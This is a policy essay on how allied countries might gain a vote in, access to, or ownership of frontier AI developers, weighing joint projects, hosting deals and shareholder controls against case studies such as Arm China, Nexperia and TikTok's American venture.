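In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects allies in a US-led AI partnership to have no formal votes. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks Washington would refuse any arrangement where it could be outvoted or face gridlock. His model is the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from allied countries. Those countries fall into three tiers by how much they pay, and higher tiers get more technology, better access to subcontracts and earlier delivery. The United States would likewise make the AI partnership's decisions after consulting its allies, and an ally that disliked the result could leave.

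The value of an ally's right to leave depends on how the allies get access to the model. Belfield describes two options. Users in every member country could reach the model through one central interface, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local customers. He compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations under inspection. Unlike fuel, though, the weights are not used up, so a licensee could keep a copy and go on running it after its country left. If the allies had only the interface, one that left would lose access the same day, so threatening to leave would give it little leverage unless the project needed its money or its chipmaking machines.

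Abecassis and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership without the United States or China. They call the potential members "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but could not sustain a frontier developer alone. These countries must now either depend on foreign models, which their owners can restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. The founders would decide later whether to license the joint models, run them centrally or release them openly. Members would share research findings, including industrial secrets they develop together. This is a clearer commitment to share knowledge than the one in Forethought's draft treaty.

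The obstacle is that the allies have far less computing power than the United States. In October 2025, by the blueprint's figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but most of the chips would come from American companies, so the US government could still withhold them. The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American laboratories long ago and may not want to return.

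Whether such countries can afford frontier training runs depends on which forecast is right. The blueprint projects that the most expensive run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and its growth rate of 2.4 times a year would bring that to about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the eight smaller founders in its design would owe $150 billion for a single run. The blueprint's projection may well be too low, since it gives $1.1 billion for 2026, a year for which Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

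France, Germany and the European Commission have announced a smaller venture, the European Frontier AI Initiative, which they planned to launch in early 2026. It would be a non-profit organisation funded by public and private money and open to partners from outside the EU. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, supports the plan, and its paper *Frontier AI initiative* recommends bringing in Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The paper also advises against requiring consensus, which has slowed earlier European ventures. The Initiative has a built-in exit, because it would hand successful projects to private companies once private investors could take over. The governments would then have to decide what the companies owed the states that had paid for the research.

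The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AI development to private companies instead of a joint public project. People, funds and governments all over the world would buy shares in these companies, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Each company's home state would keep the power to regulate it, but would promise in law and by treaty not to nationalise it or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom notes that a project owned by the American government would exclude everyone but Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population.

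MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are already close to this model. But owning shares may give a state very little say. Bostrom describes a hypothetical company whose shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all with a thousand votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, a country with 20% of the shares would have 1.8% of the votes. The home state would also normally tax the company's profits before foreign owners received any, whereas a treaty could exempt a joint project.

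### Leaks, delay and American reluctance

Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could keep secrets. Its staff would come from many countries, and some of them might have diplomatic protection. One spy could take the code or the weights before anyone had made the model safe. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the American atomic bomb project, but he notes that several of the project's other spies were American. He replies that the United States already shares intelligence and develops weapons with its closest allies. He would put all the project's computers on American soil and have American security agencies guard them and vet the staff. But he still ranks a joint project below a purely national one for security, and he expects strict vetting to slow research and put off recruits.

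Forethought's design puts half the computers outside the United States to make an American takeover harder, but each extra site is another place thieves could attack. Four of the nine founding countries are also outside the Five Eyes. To limit these risks, the design would rely on a small founding group, very strong security and limited access for later members.

Governments may also be too slow. Bostrom thinks a treaty could take years, while people can buy shares in developers now. Forethought cites Intelsat in response, which went from an act of Congress to signed agreements in two years and launched a satellite eight months later. That is quick for a treaty, but Comsat had ordered the satellite before anyone signed, and the Europeans settled early because they had no alternative. The Dutch and the South Koreans have more bargaining power today, and Forethought concedes that this could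 lengthen the talks. Belfield would start with a pilot that orders one generation of chips in advance and trains one model. He would commit more money only if the pilot worked. However, the F-35, his own example, gives reason for caution because it is notorious for running late and over budget.

The hardest thing to explain is why the United States would agree. In the 1960s it chose a joint system under little pressure, because a network imposed from Washington would have won it few friends. Today it hopes to win friends by selling them chips and access to American models, without giving them a vote. Under Forethought's proposal, it would get shared costs, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. If these benefits didn't persuade it, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival project.

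Forethought admits that many of these threats seem very unlikely now. They would become more credible if governments believed AI was about to start improving itself very fast, but Forethought considers this the less likely case. Belfield also doubts that East Asian allies would defy the country that protects them from China. American policy has since moved further from a shared project. Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad would discourage the overseas construction that Forethought wants for half of the project's computers.

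## What host countries want: access, know-how or their own developer

An ally that cannot get a vote over an American model may still attract part of the company that makes it. Hosting some of the developer's computers, staff or legal entities would give the country something to withhold if the developer broke a contract. The country could also tax part of the revenue, and local engineers could learn on the job. People who hold this third view would leave the developer privately owned, mostly by Americans. Others think a country is safe only if it owns a developer itself, alone or with allies.

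Anton Leicht's March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* makes a detailed case for attracting part of a developer. Leicht works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and writes about "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that have considerable wealth or industry. Days before the essay was published, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would mean the company lost its business with the Pentagon and its contractors. Some Europeans hoped Anthropic would leave America altogether.

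### Why a developer cannot simply move

Leicht thinks this hope misunderstands what a developer is. Engineers can move to Paris, but a developer's ability to compete depends mainly on its computers, which stay where they are. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a 2.2-gigawatt project in the United States. It had more capacity from Google, and Anthropic (2025) had announced a further $50 billion for data centres, starting in Texas and New York. EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 AI chips, or one for every 17 or 18 that Anthropic was getting from Amazon. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and Europe also has private data centres, but a company racing American rivals could not wait years for Europe to catch up. Anthropic's plans have since grown, and in November the headline of the Financial Times' *Inside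 the $900bn data centre bet behind Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) put their cost at $900 billion.

Anthropic also needed American investors. Leicht argued that the company wanted to be the first big AI company to go public, and that moving to Europe would mean starting again on an exchange with less capital. Anthropic is now preparing to list in the United States at a value that could exceed $2 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*.

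Washington could also punish a company that left by requiring licences to export chips to it and to let it use computers in America remotely. The company might then be unable to get the million chips. For the same reason, Leicht thinks a public offer from Europe would give Anthropic no bargaining power. The administration knows the company cannot accept, and the company would have to refuse loudly to prove its loyalty.

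### What a host gains from a part

Leicht would therefore go step by step, until allied democracies host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. Host countries would mainly gain a way to enforce contracts. Suppose the developer in the example venture breaches the licence by withholding its newest model from the host state. The host can shut the site, which stops the developer from using the chips there for anyone else. At the $30 billion a gigawatt expected for Stargate UAE, a 500-megawatt site costs $15 billion, and the developer's 51% share is worth $7.65 billion. Losing the use of that share is a real penalty, but the host state's fund also loses the use of its own $7.35 billion share. The penalty is smaller if the developer only rents the site.

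A host country can shut down the site, but that will not bring back the missing model. Only the developer can supply the next set of weights, and it needs its home state's permission.

Leicht also describes a larger threat, that allied countries could together take 10% of the world's inference computing offline and so raise prices everywhere. He compares their position to that of oil producers with small shares of world supply. A government would hesitate to do this if its own hospitals depended on the same machines. Developers might accept the risk anyway, because the American government can also shut down a data centre, and a company with sites in several countries is less exposed to any one of them.

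The tax argument is that AI may replace workers whose income tax pays for public services, while the profits appear in the United States. A host country would get a share of those profits, but Leicht concedes that American corporate tax is low, so hosts would have to offer large tax breaks and the revenue "wouldn't be that impressive".

Leicht proposes that a group of allies start by asking developers what would attract them. He expects the offer to include long government contracts, including security work like that which Anthropic was losing at the Pentagon. State investment funds, pension funds and old industrial companies could supply capital. Countries that make chipmaking equipment could give developers preferential access to it for the developers' own chip designs. Hosts would also have to issue permits quickly for data centres and the power plants that supply them. Canada and the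 EU would start the group, ideally with Britain. Members would share the costs and revenue, since only some would get data centres. The group would keep Washington informed and let it set limits on technology transfer.

He also wants host countries to relax copyright and data-protection law for developers that expand there, so that these developers can train models at least as freely as in the United States. He fears that otherwise developers will have a large presence in host countries but keep their most valuable work in the United States.

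Anthropic's expansion so far fits that fear. In September it signed its first Australian lease, at a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus about 250 kilometres from Brisbane. The facility is for running models, not training them, according to a source cited in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. In October it leased capacity in Nova Scotia, its first in Canada. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the company also opened an office in Singapore and agreed to work with its government on AI safety and model evaluation. Anthropic is reportedly setting up a consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

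At the end of November, the Australian state of Queensland postponed its decision on the A$32 billion campus until 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*). A host evidently has power over a site before anyone builds it. But here the state government holds that power, while the national government deals with Anthropic and Washington over access to models, so the government demanding access may not be the one that can threaten to block the campus.

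### Austria's letter

Austria made the kind of public offer that Leicht had advised against. In June 2026, after an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology. He asked the EU to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" there, and offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He argued the company would attract talent, keep capital in Europe and help shape standards without undermining European firms, according to insider.gr's *Αυστρία*. Britain had already invited Anthropic to expand there in April, according to ServerNews' *Австрия призвала Евросоюз привлечь Anthropic на свою территорию*.

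Pröll wanted Anthropic's headquarters in Europe, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. But his letter did not specify whether he meant a European subsidiary, an arrangement to keep data in Europe, an equity stake or something looser, as The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) pointed out.

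These options would protect Europe to different degrees. Keeping data in Europe would have made no difference in June, because the American order restricted who could use the models, regardless of where customers stored their files. An equity stake would have given Europe a claim on profits but would not have kept the models on. A subsidiary could have helped only if it already held the weights and could lawfully keep running them, and it is unclear whether American export controls would still have applied. Moving the headquarters to Vienna would still leave most of the chips in America.

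Neither the Commission nor Anthropic seems to have answered Pröll in public. Two weeks before news of the letter, Virkkunen had called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). In early July she leaned towards building models in Europe, saying that it could not rely only on foreign suppliers for capabilities crucial to its security and that failing to build leading models would cost more than building them, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. The Commission also planned guidance to help large institutions get access to advanced models, and a secure platform for testing AI.

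On 14 July Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared before a European Parliament committee that had asked for the company's head of public policy. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg said Anthropic would work with the American government on a lasting framework that customers and other governments could rely on. That is a promise to seek better terms from Washington, which would still have authority over the company.

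### The terms to ask for

A country that expects to stay dependent can still bargain. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht matches contract terms to three dangers. If the exporter raises prices, a buyer can protect itself if it is able to switch suppliers. If the exporter rations supply when chips are scarce, contracts help less, because nobody can stockpile AI services and an exporter can always claim a shortage. The buyer can reduce the damage by buying from sites in several countries and by keeping some computing at home. If the exporter cuts the buyer off completely, the buyer needs secure data centres at home and corresponding contracts for national security. It also needs a fallback developer in an allied country, such as Mistral, even if that developer is somewhat weaker.

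Chatham House, the London think tank, wants governments to sign bilateral agreements that guarantee access, settle who controls the data and state when either side may suspend the arrangement. Such a treaty would bind the developer's home state, unlike a contract with the developer alone. Chatham House also advises countries to ask for technology transfer when they commit to a deal, while they can still withhold land, energy and market access. It recommends that they keep staff who can integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and that those wanting the option to switch suppliers set aside money and line up alternatives in advance.

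In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for Australia's United States Studies Centre, Hannah Merchant (2026) wants Australia to get the same models as American users, at full capability, and a reliable supply of American-run computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She proposes that Washington exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, much as it already allows licence-free defence trade under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Developers would promise timely releases and fair prices. Cloud companies would guarantee capacity and continuity in exchange for planning approval and grid connections. Merchant wants the agreement with Washington to stand alone, because tying a similar British deal to unrelated trade issues allowed the United States to suspend it.

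Merchant's most ambitious idea is for Australia to host training. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, while Australia has land, sunshine and a record of hosting secret American facilities such as Pine Gap. A company that had installed a training cluster there could not easily withdraw it, so Australia could ask for better access. Aschenbrenner saw the same dependence as the danger of training abroad. Merchant thinks a close ally gains influence by being useful and trusted, and that threatening to withhold its assets would destroy their value. If she is right, Australia could not punish Washington for breaking a promise. Leicht argues that a host can threaten to switch off the site, but by Merchant's reasoning Australia would then lose the trust that brought the site there.

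Australia would also need to evaluate the models it receives. Its AI Safety Institute gets A$7.5 million a year, compared with A$132 million for Britain's. Merchant therefore proposes limiting the institute to national-security tests, where Australia's cyber agency and Five Eyes membership give the country something to offer American developers.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their computing and largest training runs, while each country builds its own applications on top. Members would get rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property in return for their contributions. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate or block decisions. Members could still work with American companies, but could not divert shared assets. The group's best asset may be its spending. EU public bodies buy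 about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the €10 billion of public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Those are not expected to operate until about mid-2028.

### A developer of their own

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier models determine economic and military power, and no ally can trust Washington to share them, a country would need to own a frontier developer at almost any price. He adds that no middle power could afford one alone, and names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders of a joint developer, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea.

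The project would work like a private company, with about seven highly paid founders in charge. Each government would appoint a "czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with a team of experts, to pass information and concerns between the project and the government without interfering in technical work. The founding members would have votes, but Leicht does not say how these would be divided. He puts the total cost at about $500 billion over four years.

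| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Energy, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
| Supercomputers taken over or rented until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing developers such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| American AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | $3 billion |
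| Payments to regions, industries and households to limit opposition | $80 billion |
| Total of these items | $486–511 billion |

Leicht offers these figures as rough guesses, and some are inconsistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying each of them $5–8 million a year, as he proposes, would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the total, which depends far more on the cost of computing. Leicht based that cost on the build-out then scheduled for one major American developer. The $900 billion figure for Anthropic's data centres is three times his whole computing budget. $500 billion now looks low, although Anthropic's figure may cover a longer period and the company has many more customers to serve than the project would at first.

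Even this project would at first depend on the United States for chips and AI agents. If Washington blocked chip sales, members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and raw materials, as well as memory chips if East Asian countries had joined. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would then lobby for the sales to continue. He admits the bet is very risky and would use up leverage that could otherwise secure access to American models.

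A member that left early would lose its equity. If the project were failing, this penalty would be weakest because the equity would be worth little, and members would also have the most reason to leave. Leicht therefore also wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance. Neither measure would recover knowledge, because researchers in a country that left could stay there and work for its government.

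Leicht expects some readers to treat all this as a plan and others as proof that the idea cannot work. He predicts that "none of this will happen". Merchant cites an estimate of the same size as a reason for Australia not to try. An Australian proposal for government-owned "AI factories" would cost up to A$5 billion, less than 1% of that estimate.

He also rejects a cheaper developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds the best models, he argues, a weaker model is no substitute, and if it doesn't, importing is better. But his earlier *Import Imperatives* recommended such a developer as a fallback. The earlier advice seems sounder for short interruptions. The June cut-off lasted just over two weeks, and a hospital that lost its usual model for that long would much rather have a weaker one than none.

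### Running, adapting and training

These writers all want host countries to learn something, but they mean different things by it.

| Ability | Who wants it for host countries | What the developer must share |
|---|---|---|
| Running and checking a finished model | Chatham House; Merchant, for evaluation | Access to the model, sometimes on local machines |
| Adapting a model to local needs | Brookings, for industry and public services | A restricted tool or the weights; nothing if the weights are already public |
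| Training a new frontier model | Leicht in *The Moonshot* | Code, data recipes and experienced staff |

Merchant asks for the least know-how. She would let American cloud companies run most of Australia's AI, so few Australians would need to learn how to run it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skill, but a developer can allow it without revealing how it trained the model. This may be why developers sign evaluation agreements fairly readily, as Anthropic did with Singapore.

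Brookings puts more value on adapting models, because European and Asian companies have data from factories, power grids and hospitals that American developers lack. The Japanese consortium Noetra, which Brookings prefers as a starting point, goes further and trains its own models for robots. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's project, so it is learning to train models without trying to match frontier models.

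Under Leicht's proposal to bring training abroad, local engineers would not necessarily learn how to train models. The developer could bring its own staff and keep local engineers away from the code, and the US government could forbid it to share more. In *The Moonshot* he relies instead on hiring people from American developers, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects this to become harder as developers restrict what each employee can see and give more of the work to AI agents. A country that wants its own developer may therefore gain more from a small research office, whose staff it might later hire, than from a large data centre that only runs finished models.

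## Do shares and board seats give control?

A state fund that pays for 49% of a venture will expect a say in it, whether or not its engineers ever learn to train a model. How much say it gets depends mainly on the shareholders' agreement, the owners' contract on who appoints the directors and which decisions need whose consent. It also depends on whether the people at the site obey the board.

### What 51% can decide

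Shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares. They elect the board of directors, which makes the main business decisions and appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day. With 51%, the developer in the example venture would win any vote that needs a simple majority. But company law in many countries requires two thirds or three quarters of the votes to change a company's constitution or wind it up, so a 49% owner can block those decisions even if the agreement doesn't cover them.

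Suppose the agreement gives the developer three directors and the fund two. Ordinary business takes three votes, so the developer can decide it alone. Reserved matters, which need the minority owner's consent, take four, so the developer has to win over at least one of the fund's directors. Forethought's two-thirds rule for its allied project has the same purpose. The owners can negotiate which matters are reserved.

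| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | 3, so the developer decides alone | Not applicable |
| Set prices, accept or turn away customers | 3, developer alone | Not applicable |
| Decide who may enter the site or log in | 3, developer alone | Not applicable |
| Pass a budget up to 10% above last year's | 3, developer alone | Not applicable |
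| Pass a larger budget or borrow money | 4 | Last year's budget continues |
| Replace the operator | 4 | The present operator stays |
| Sell or mortgage the site or its chips | 4 | The company keeps them |
| Issue new shares | 4 | The owners stay at 51% and 49% |
| Wind up the company | 4 | The company carries on |

A failed vote leaves things as they are, so the starting position matters a great deal. If the developer runs the site from the first day, it loses little by making the operator's replacement a reserved matter. If a company from the host state runs the site, the developer's three votes are not enough to remove that company under the same clause.

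Deadlock is most likely over money. Suppose that in the fourth year the developer wants to spend $3 billion on new chips. The fund's directors refuse to approve the budget until the developer teaches forty of the fund's engineers how it trains models, which the licence does not oblige it to do. Last year's budget stays in place, so the venture keeps using its old chips. The developer still makes every daily decision, but the business is falling behind its competitors.

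Shareholders' agreements usually send such disputes to the heads of the two owners, and then to a mediator or arbitrator. An arbitrator can interpret a contract but is poorly qualified to judge whether a company should buy chips. The agreement could give the developer's chairman a casting vote. That would end the deadlock, but only by removing the fund's veto.

Some agreements instead have a buy-sell clause, under which one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at it. If the developer valued the whole company at the $15 billion its site cost, the fund could sell its share for $7.35 billion or buy the developer's for $7.65 billion. The developer therefore has a reason to name a fair price. But the clause favours the owner with more cash, which here is probably the state fund. If the home state refused to let the fund take over the chips, only the developer could buy.

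The developer's majority also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer licenses its model to a company whose board it controls. If the developer withheld its newest model, the venture might have a claim against it, but the developer would have appointed three of the five directors deciding whether to sue. A careful fund would insist that its two directors alone decide on such claims, a right that could matter more to it than all its vetoes.

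A government can also get a veto through a golden share, which covers named decisions whatever fraction of the company the government owns. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that U.S. Steel gave the White House a golden share to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and that the government can use it to veto plant shutdowns. A host state might want a similar veto over the developer closing the data centre.

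A developer can control access to the machines without owning the building if it operates the site, as OpenAI and Oracle are to do at Stargate UAE. The landlord still controls the surrounding land and perhaps the building's power supply. The partners can also split a venture into two companies with different majority owners, as the American chip designer AMD did in China.

### The American rules for foreign-owned defence contractors

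The United States has a detailed system for letting foreigners own a company without learning its secrets. It applies to contractors that handle classified information, and the binding rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Officials choose an agreement according to how much power the foreign owner has. *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes the main types of agreement.

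| Agreement | Foreign owner's position | What the owner may decide | What the owner may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few shares to appoint a director, for example 10% | How to vote its shares | Nothing classified, which the board certifies every year |
| Security control agreement | A board seat without control, for example 25% | Business questions, through its director | Business matters, nothing classified |
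| Special security agreement | Ownership or effective control | Business questions, with a minority of the board | Business matters, nothing classified or export-controlled without authorisation |
| Proxy agreement | Ownership or effective control | Five major decisions | What it learns from permitted consultations, with no routine visits |

Under a special security agreement, even an owner with all the shares has only one or two directors of its own. The board also includes three outside directors and one or two of the company's officers. The outside directors are American citizens with security clearance and no earlier connection to the company or its owner. According to slides from a 2023 briefing hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, the outside directors must outnumber the owner's. The outside directors and the cleared officers form a committee that supervises security,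 which excludes the owner's directors.

A proxy agreement goes further by having three cleared Americans vote the foreign owner's shares as they see fit. They need the owner's consent only to sell all or a substantial part of the company's assets, mortgage them, merge or reorganise the company, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust is almost identical, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. Under either arrangement, the owner gives up nearly all its influence, and in return the company can compete for work at any level of secrecy. Under a special security agreement, by contrast, the government may first have to decide that giving the company access to the most sensitive material is in the national interest.

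The five decisions would make a good short list of reserved matters for a state fund. A veto over them would protect the fund's money from a sale or merger it dislikes, and the fund would not need to see how the model works to use it. A longer list might cause trouble with the home state. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that a foreign minority owner with a veto over board decisions may need stricter terms than its shareholding alone would require.

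In addition to following the rules on directors, the contractor must separate its networks from the foreign owner's, plan how to keep unauthorised foreign staff and visitors away from protected information, and generally have a separate address. Officials review these arrangements every year and can revoke the contractor's clearance if they fail.

The example venture could copy the committee and the separate networks, but its location is a problem. The American rules protect a company in the United States, with American directors whom American courts can punish. The venture's site is in the territory of the fund's government. A security committee there could order the guards to keep officials out, but the government could use its police to get them in.

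### Arm China and the company seal

The British chip designer Arm set up Arm China with outside investors in 2018 to sell its design licences in China. Arm owned 47.3% and the Chinese private equity firm Hopu owned 36%, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. In June 2020 the owners voted 7 to 1 to replace the chief executive, Allen Wu, whom they accused of conflicts of interest. He had run an investment fund that reportedly offered Arm China's customers cheaper chip designs if they invested in the fund's companies, according to ZDNet's *Arm's fired China JV CEO refuses to leave*.

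Wu stayed in office because he held the company seal. In China, a document stamped with a company's registered seal binds the company, so whoever has the seal can usually act in its name. Wu also controlled the bank accounts, which held hundreds of millions of dollars, and hired security staff to keep Arm's executives out. eeNews Analog cites reports that licence fees reached Britain late and that Wu paid his legal costs from the company's funds.

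The owners took 22 months to remove Wu. Arm (2022) announced on 29 April 2022 that the board had voted unanimously for two new chief executives, and that the authorities in Shenzhen had registered one of them as the company's legal representative, the person who can officially act for it. Ye (2022) reported for Reuters that some staff still opposed Wu's removal. The owners had also won a board vote in 2020, but without the change in the local register that they secured in 2022.

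Arm China needed Arm's designs, but Arm apparently could not afford to withhold them because doing so would have cost it much of its Chinese income. Arm China was the exclusive channel through which Arm licensed its designs to Chinese customers, and it brought in about 24% of Arm's sales in the year to March 2023, according to the stock-market filing described by Taipei Times (2023). The filing also shows that the owners had regained little control. SoftBank, Arm's parent, held about 48% of Arm China by then, but neither SoftBank nor Arm controlled it, and firms linked to Wu were still among the local shareholders.

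An exclusive licence would create the same dependence in the example venture. The developer could instead keep the right to sell directly to customers in the host state, and write the venture's licence so that it ends if the chief executive chosen by the board cannot enter the building.

### Nexperia, where both sides lost control

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued a national security order that barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*). The minister could block or reverse the company's decisions (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia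 to Chinese Owner*). This power was much like a golden share, although the state owned no shares in Nexperia.

Nexperia's Dutch managers also went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In the first week of October, the court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns those shares, but the administrator votes them. The remaining share lets the holding company attend shareholders' meetings and receive information, according to Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court imposed roughly the same arrangement that a foreign owner accepts voluntarily under an American proxy agreement.

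On 4 October China banned certain exports by Nexperia's Chinese unit. A timeline in Caixin Global's *Wingtech Rebuts Nexperia Claims as Control Fight Threatens Global Chip Supply* (2025) dates the break between the unit and its Dutch headquarters to 18 October. Nexperia stopped paying its Chinese staff and cut their access to its computer systems. Wingtech and the Chinese unit then took over the operations in China and severed ties with the headquarters.

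Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) blames the Chinese managers and accuses them of ignoring lawful instructions, taking the company seals without cause, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. Both accounts may be true. But staff have good reason to follow a local manager who pays them when headquarters has stopped doing so.

The Dutch managers had the votes and the court's backing, but about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Both governments later relaxed their measures, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, but the company remained split. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation after finding indications that Zhang had restricted the powers of European managers and changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. It kept the administrator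 in place.

The Dutch side still supplied wafers, the silicon discs that Dongguan cuts up and packages, which gave it some leverage for a time. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. A manager who seized an AI data centre would find it harder to replace the next frontier model than a car-chip wafer, but could keep running the old model.

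The dispute was still going on in early December 2026. On 3 November Nexperia announced that it was suing Wingtech and Zhang. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Wingtech put the claim at $2 billion and rejected it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in a Dongguan court. In one, Wingtech demands all of Nexperia's shares free of charge unless the Dutch investigation stops. The Dongguan court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August.

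Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The fines for disobeying the ruling total at most €300 million. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and removed them from its accounts (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Paying the fines might be cheaper for Wingtech than giving the plants back.

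The administrator and the other court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. According to Wingtech, the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese subsidiaries while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company, but say Wingtech already controls the Chinese subsidiaries. The proposal would largely formalize the existing split.

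### TikTok's American venture

A 2024 American law threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of it in the United States. The law limited Chinese owners to a stake of less than 20%. On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture for its American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each hold 15%, ByteDance holds 19.9%, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1%. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board.

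TikTok's most valuable part is the algorithm that chooses which video a user sees next. Under the announced terms, the venture retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data inside Oracle's American data centres. ByteDance reportedly licenses the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it. TikTok's global business keeps advertising and online shopping.

The venture therefore has a working copy of the algorithm in the United States, an American operator and the right to change what it runs. ByteDance's 19.9% stake is a poor measure of how much the venture still depends on it. If ByteDance develops a better algorithm in Beijing, the venture's access to it depends on the licence, regardless of what the American owners decide.

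A host state could ask an AI developer for the same arrangement that Washington obtained for TikTok, with the weights on local machines, a local operator and a right to adapt the model. The developer would keep some income but lose most of its control. Washington succeeded because it could close a huge market to TikTok. A smaller country that made the same demand would probably lose the developer.

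### What states get for their shares

Governments that buy shares in AI developers themselves mostly get less than this. In October 2026 Canada announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, valued at $36 billion, according to Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. The government has not disclosed its percentage, but if both figures are in the same currency, the full sum would buy about 4.4% at that valuation. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the deal would give Canada "a seat at the table", which could mean a board seat or just regular meetings.

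Cohere also promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, although it merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha in September. Cohere has more than 60 other investors, so Canada could not stop a move with its own votes alone, and whether it can enforce the promise depends on the contract. Keith Jansa, who heads Canada's Digital Governance Council, pointed out that a country can develop its own models without controlling the infrastructure they run on or the data they use.

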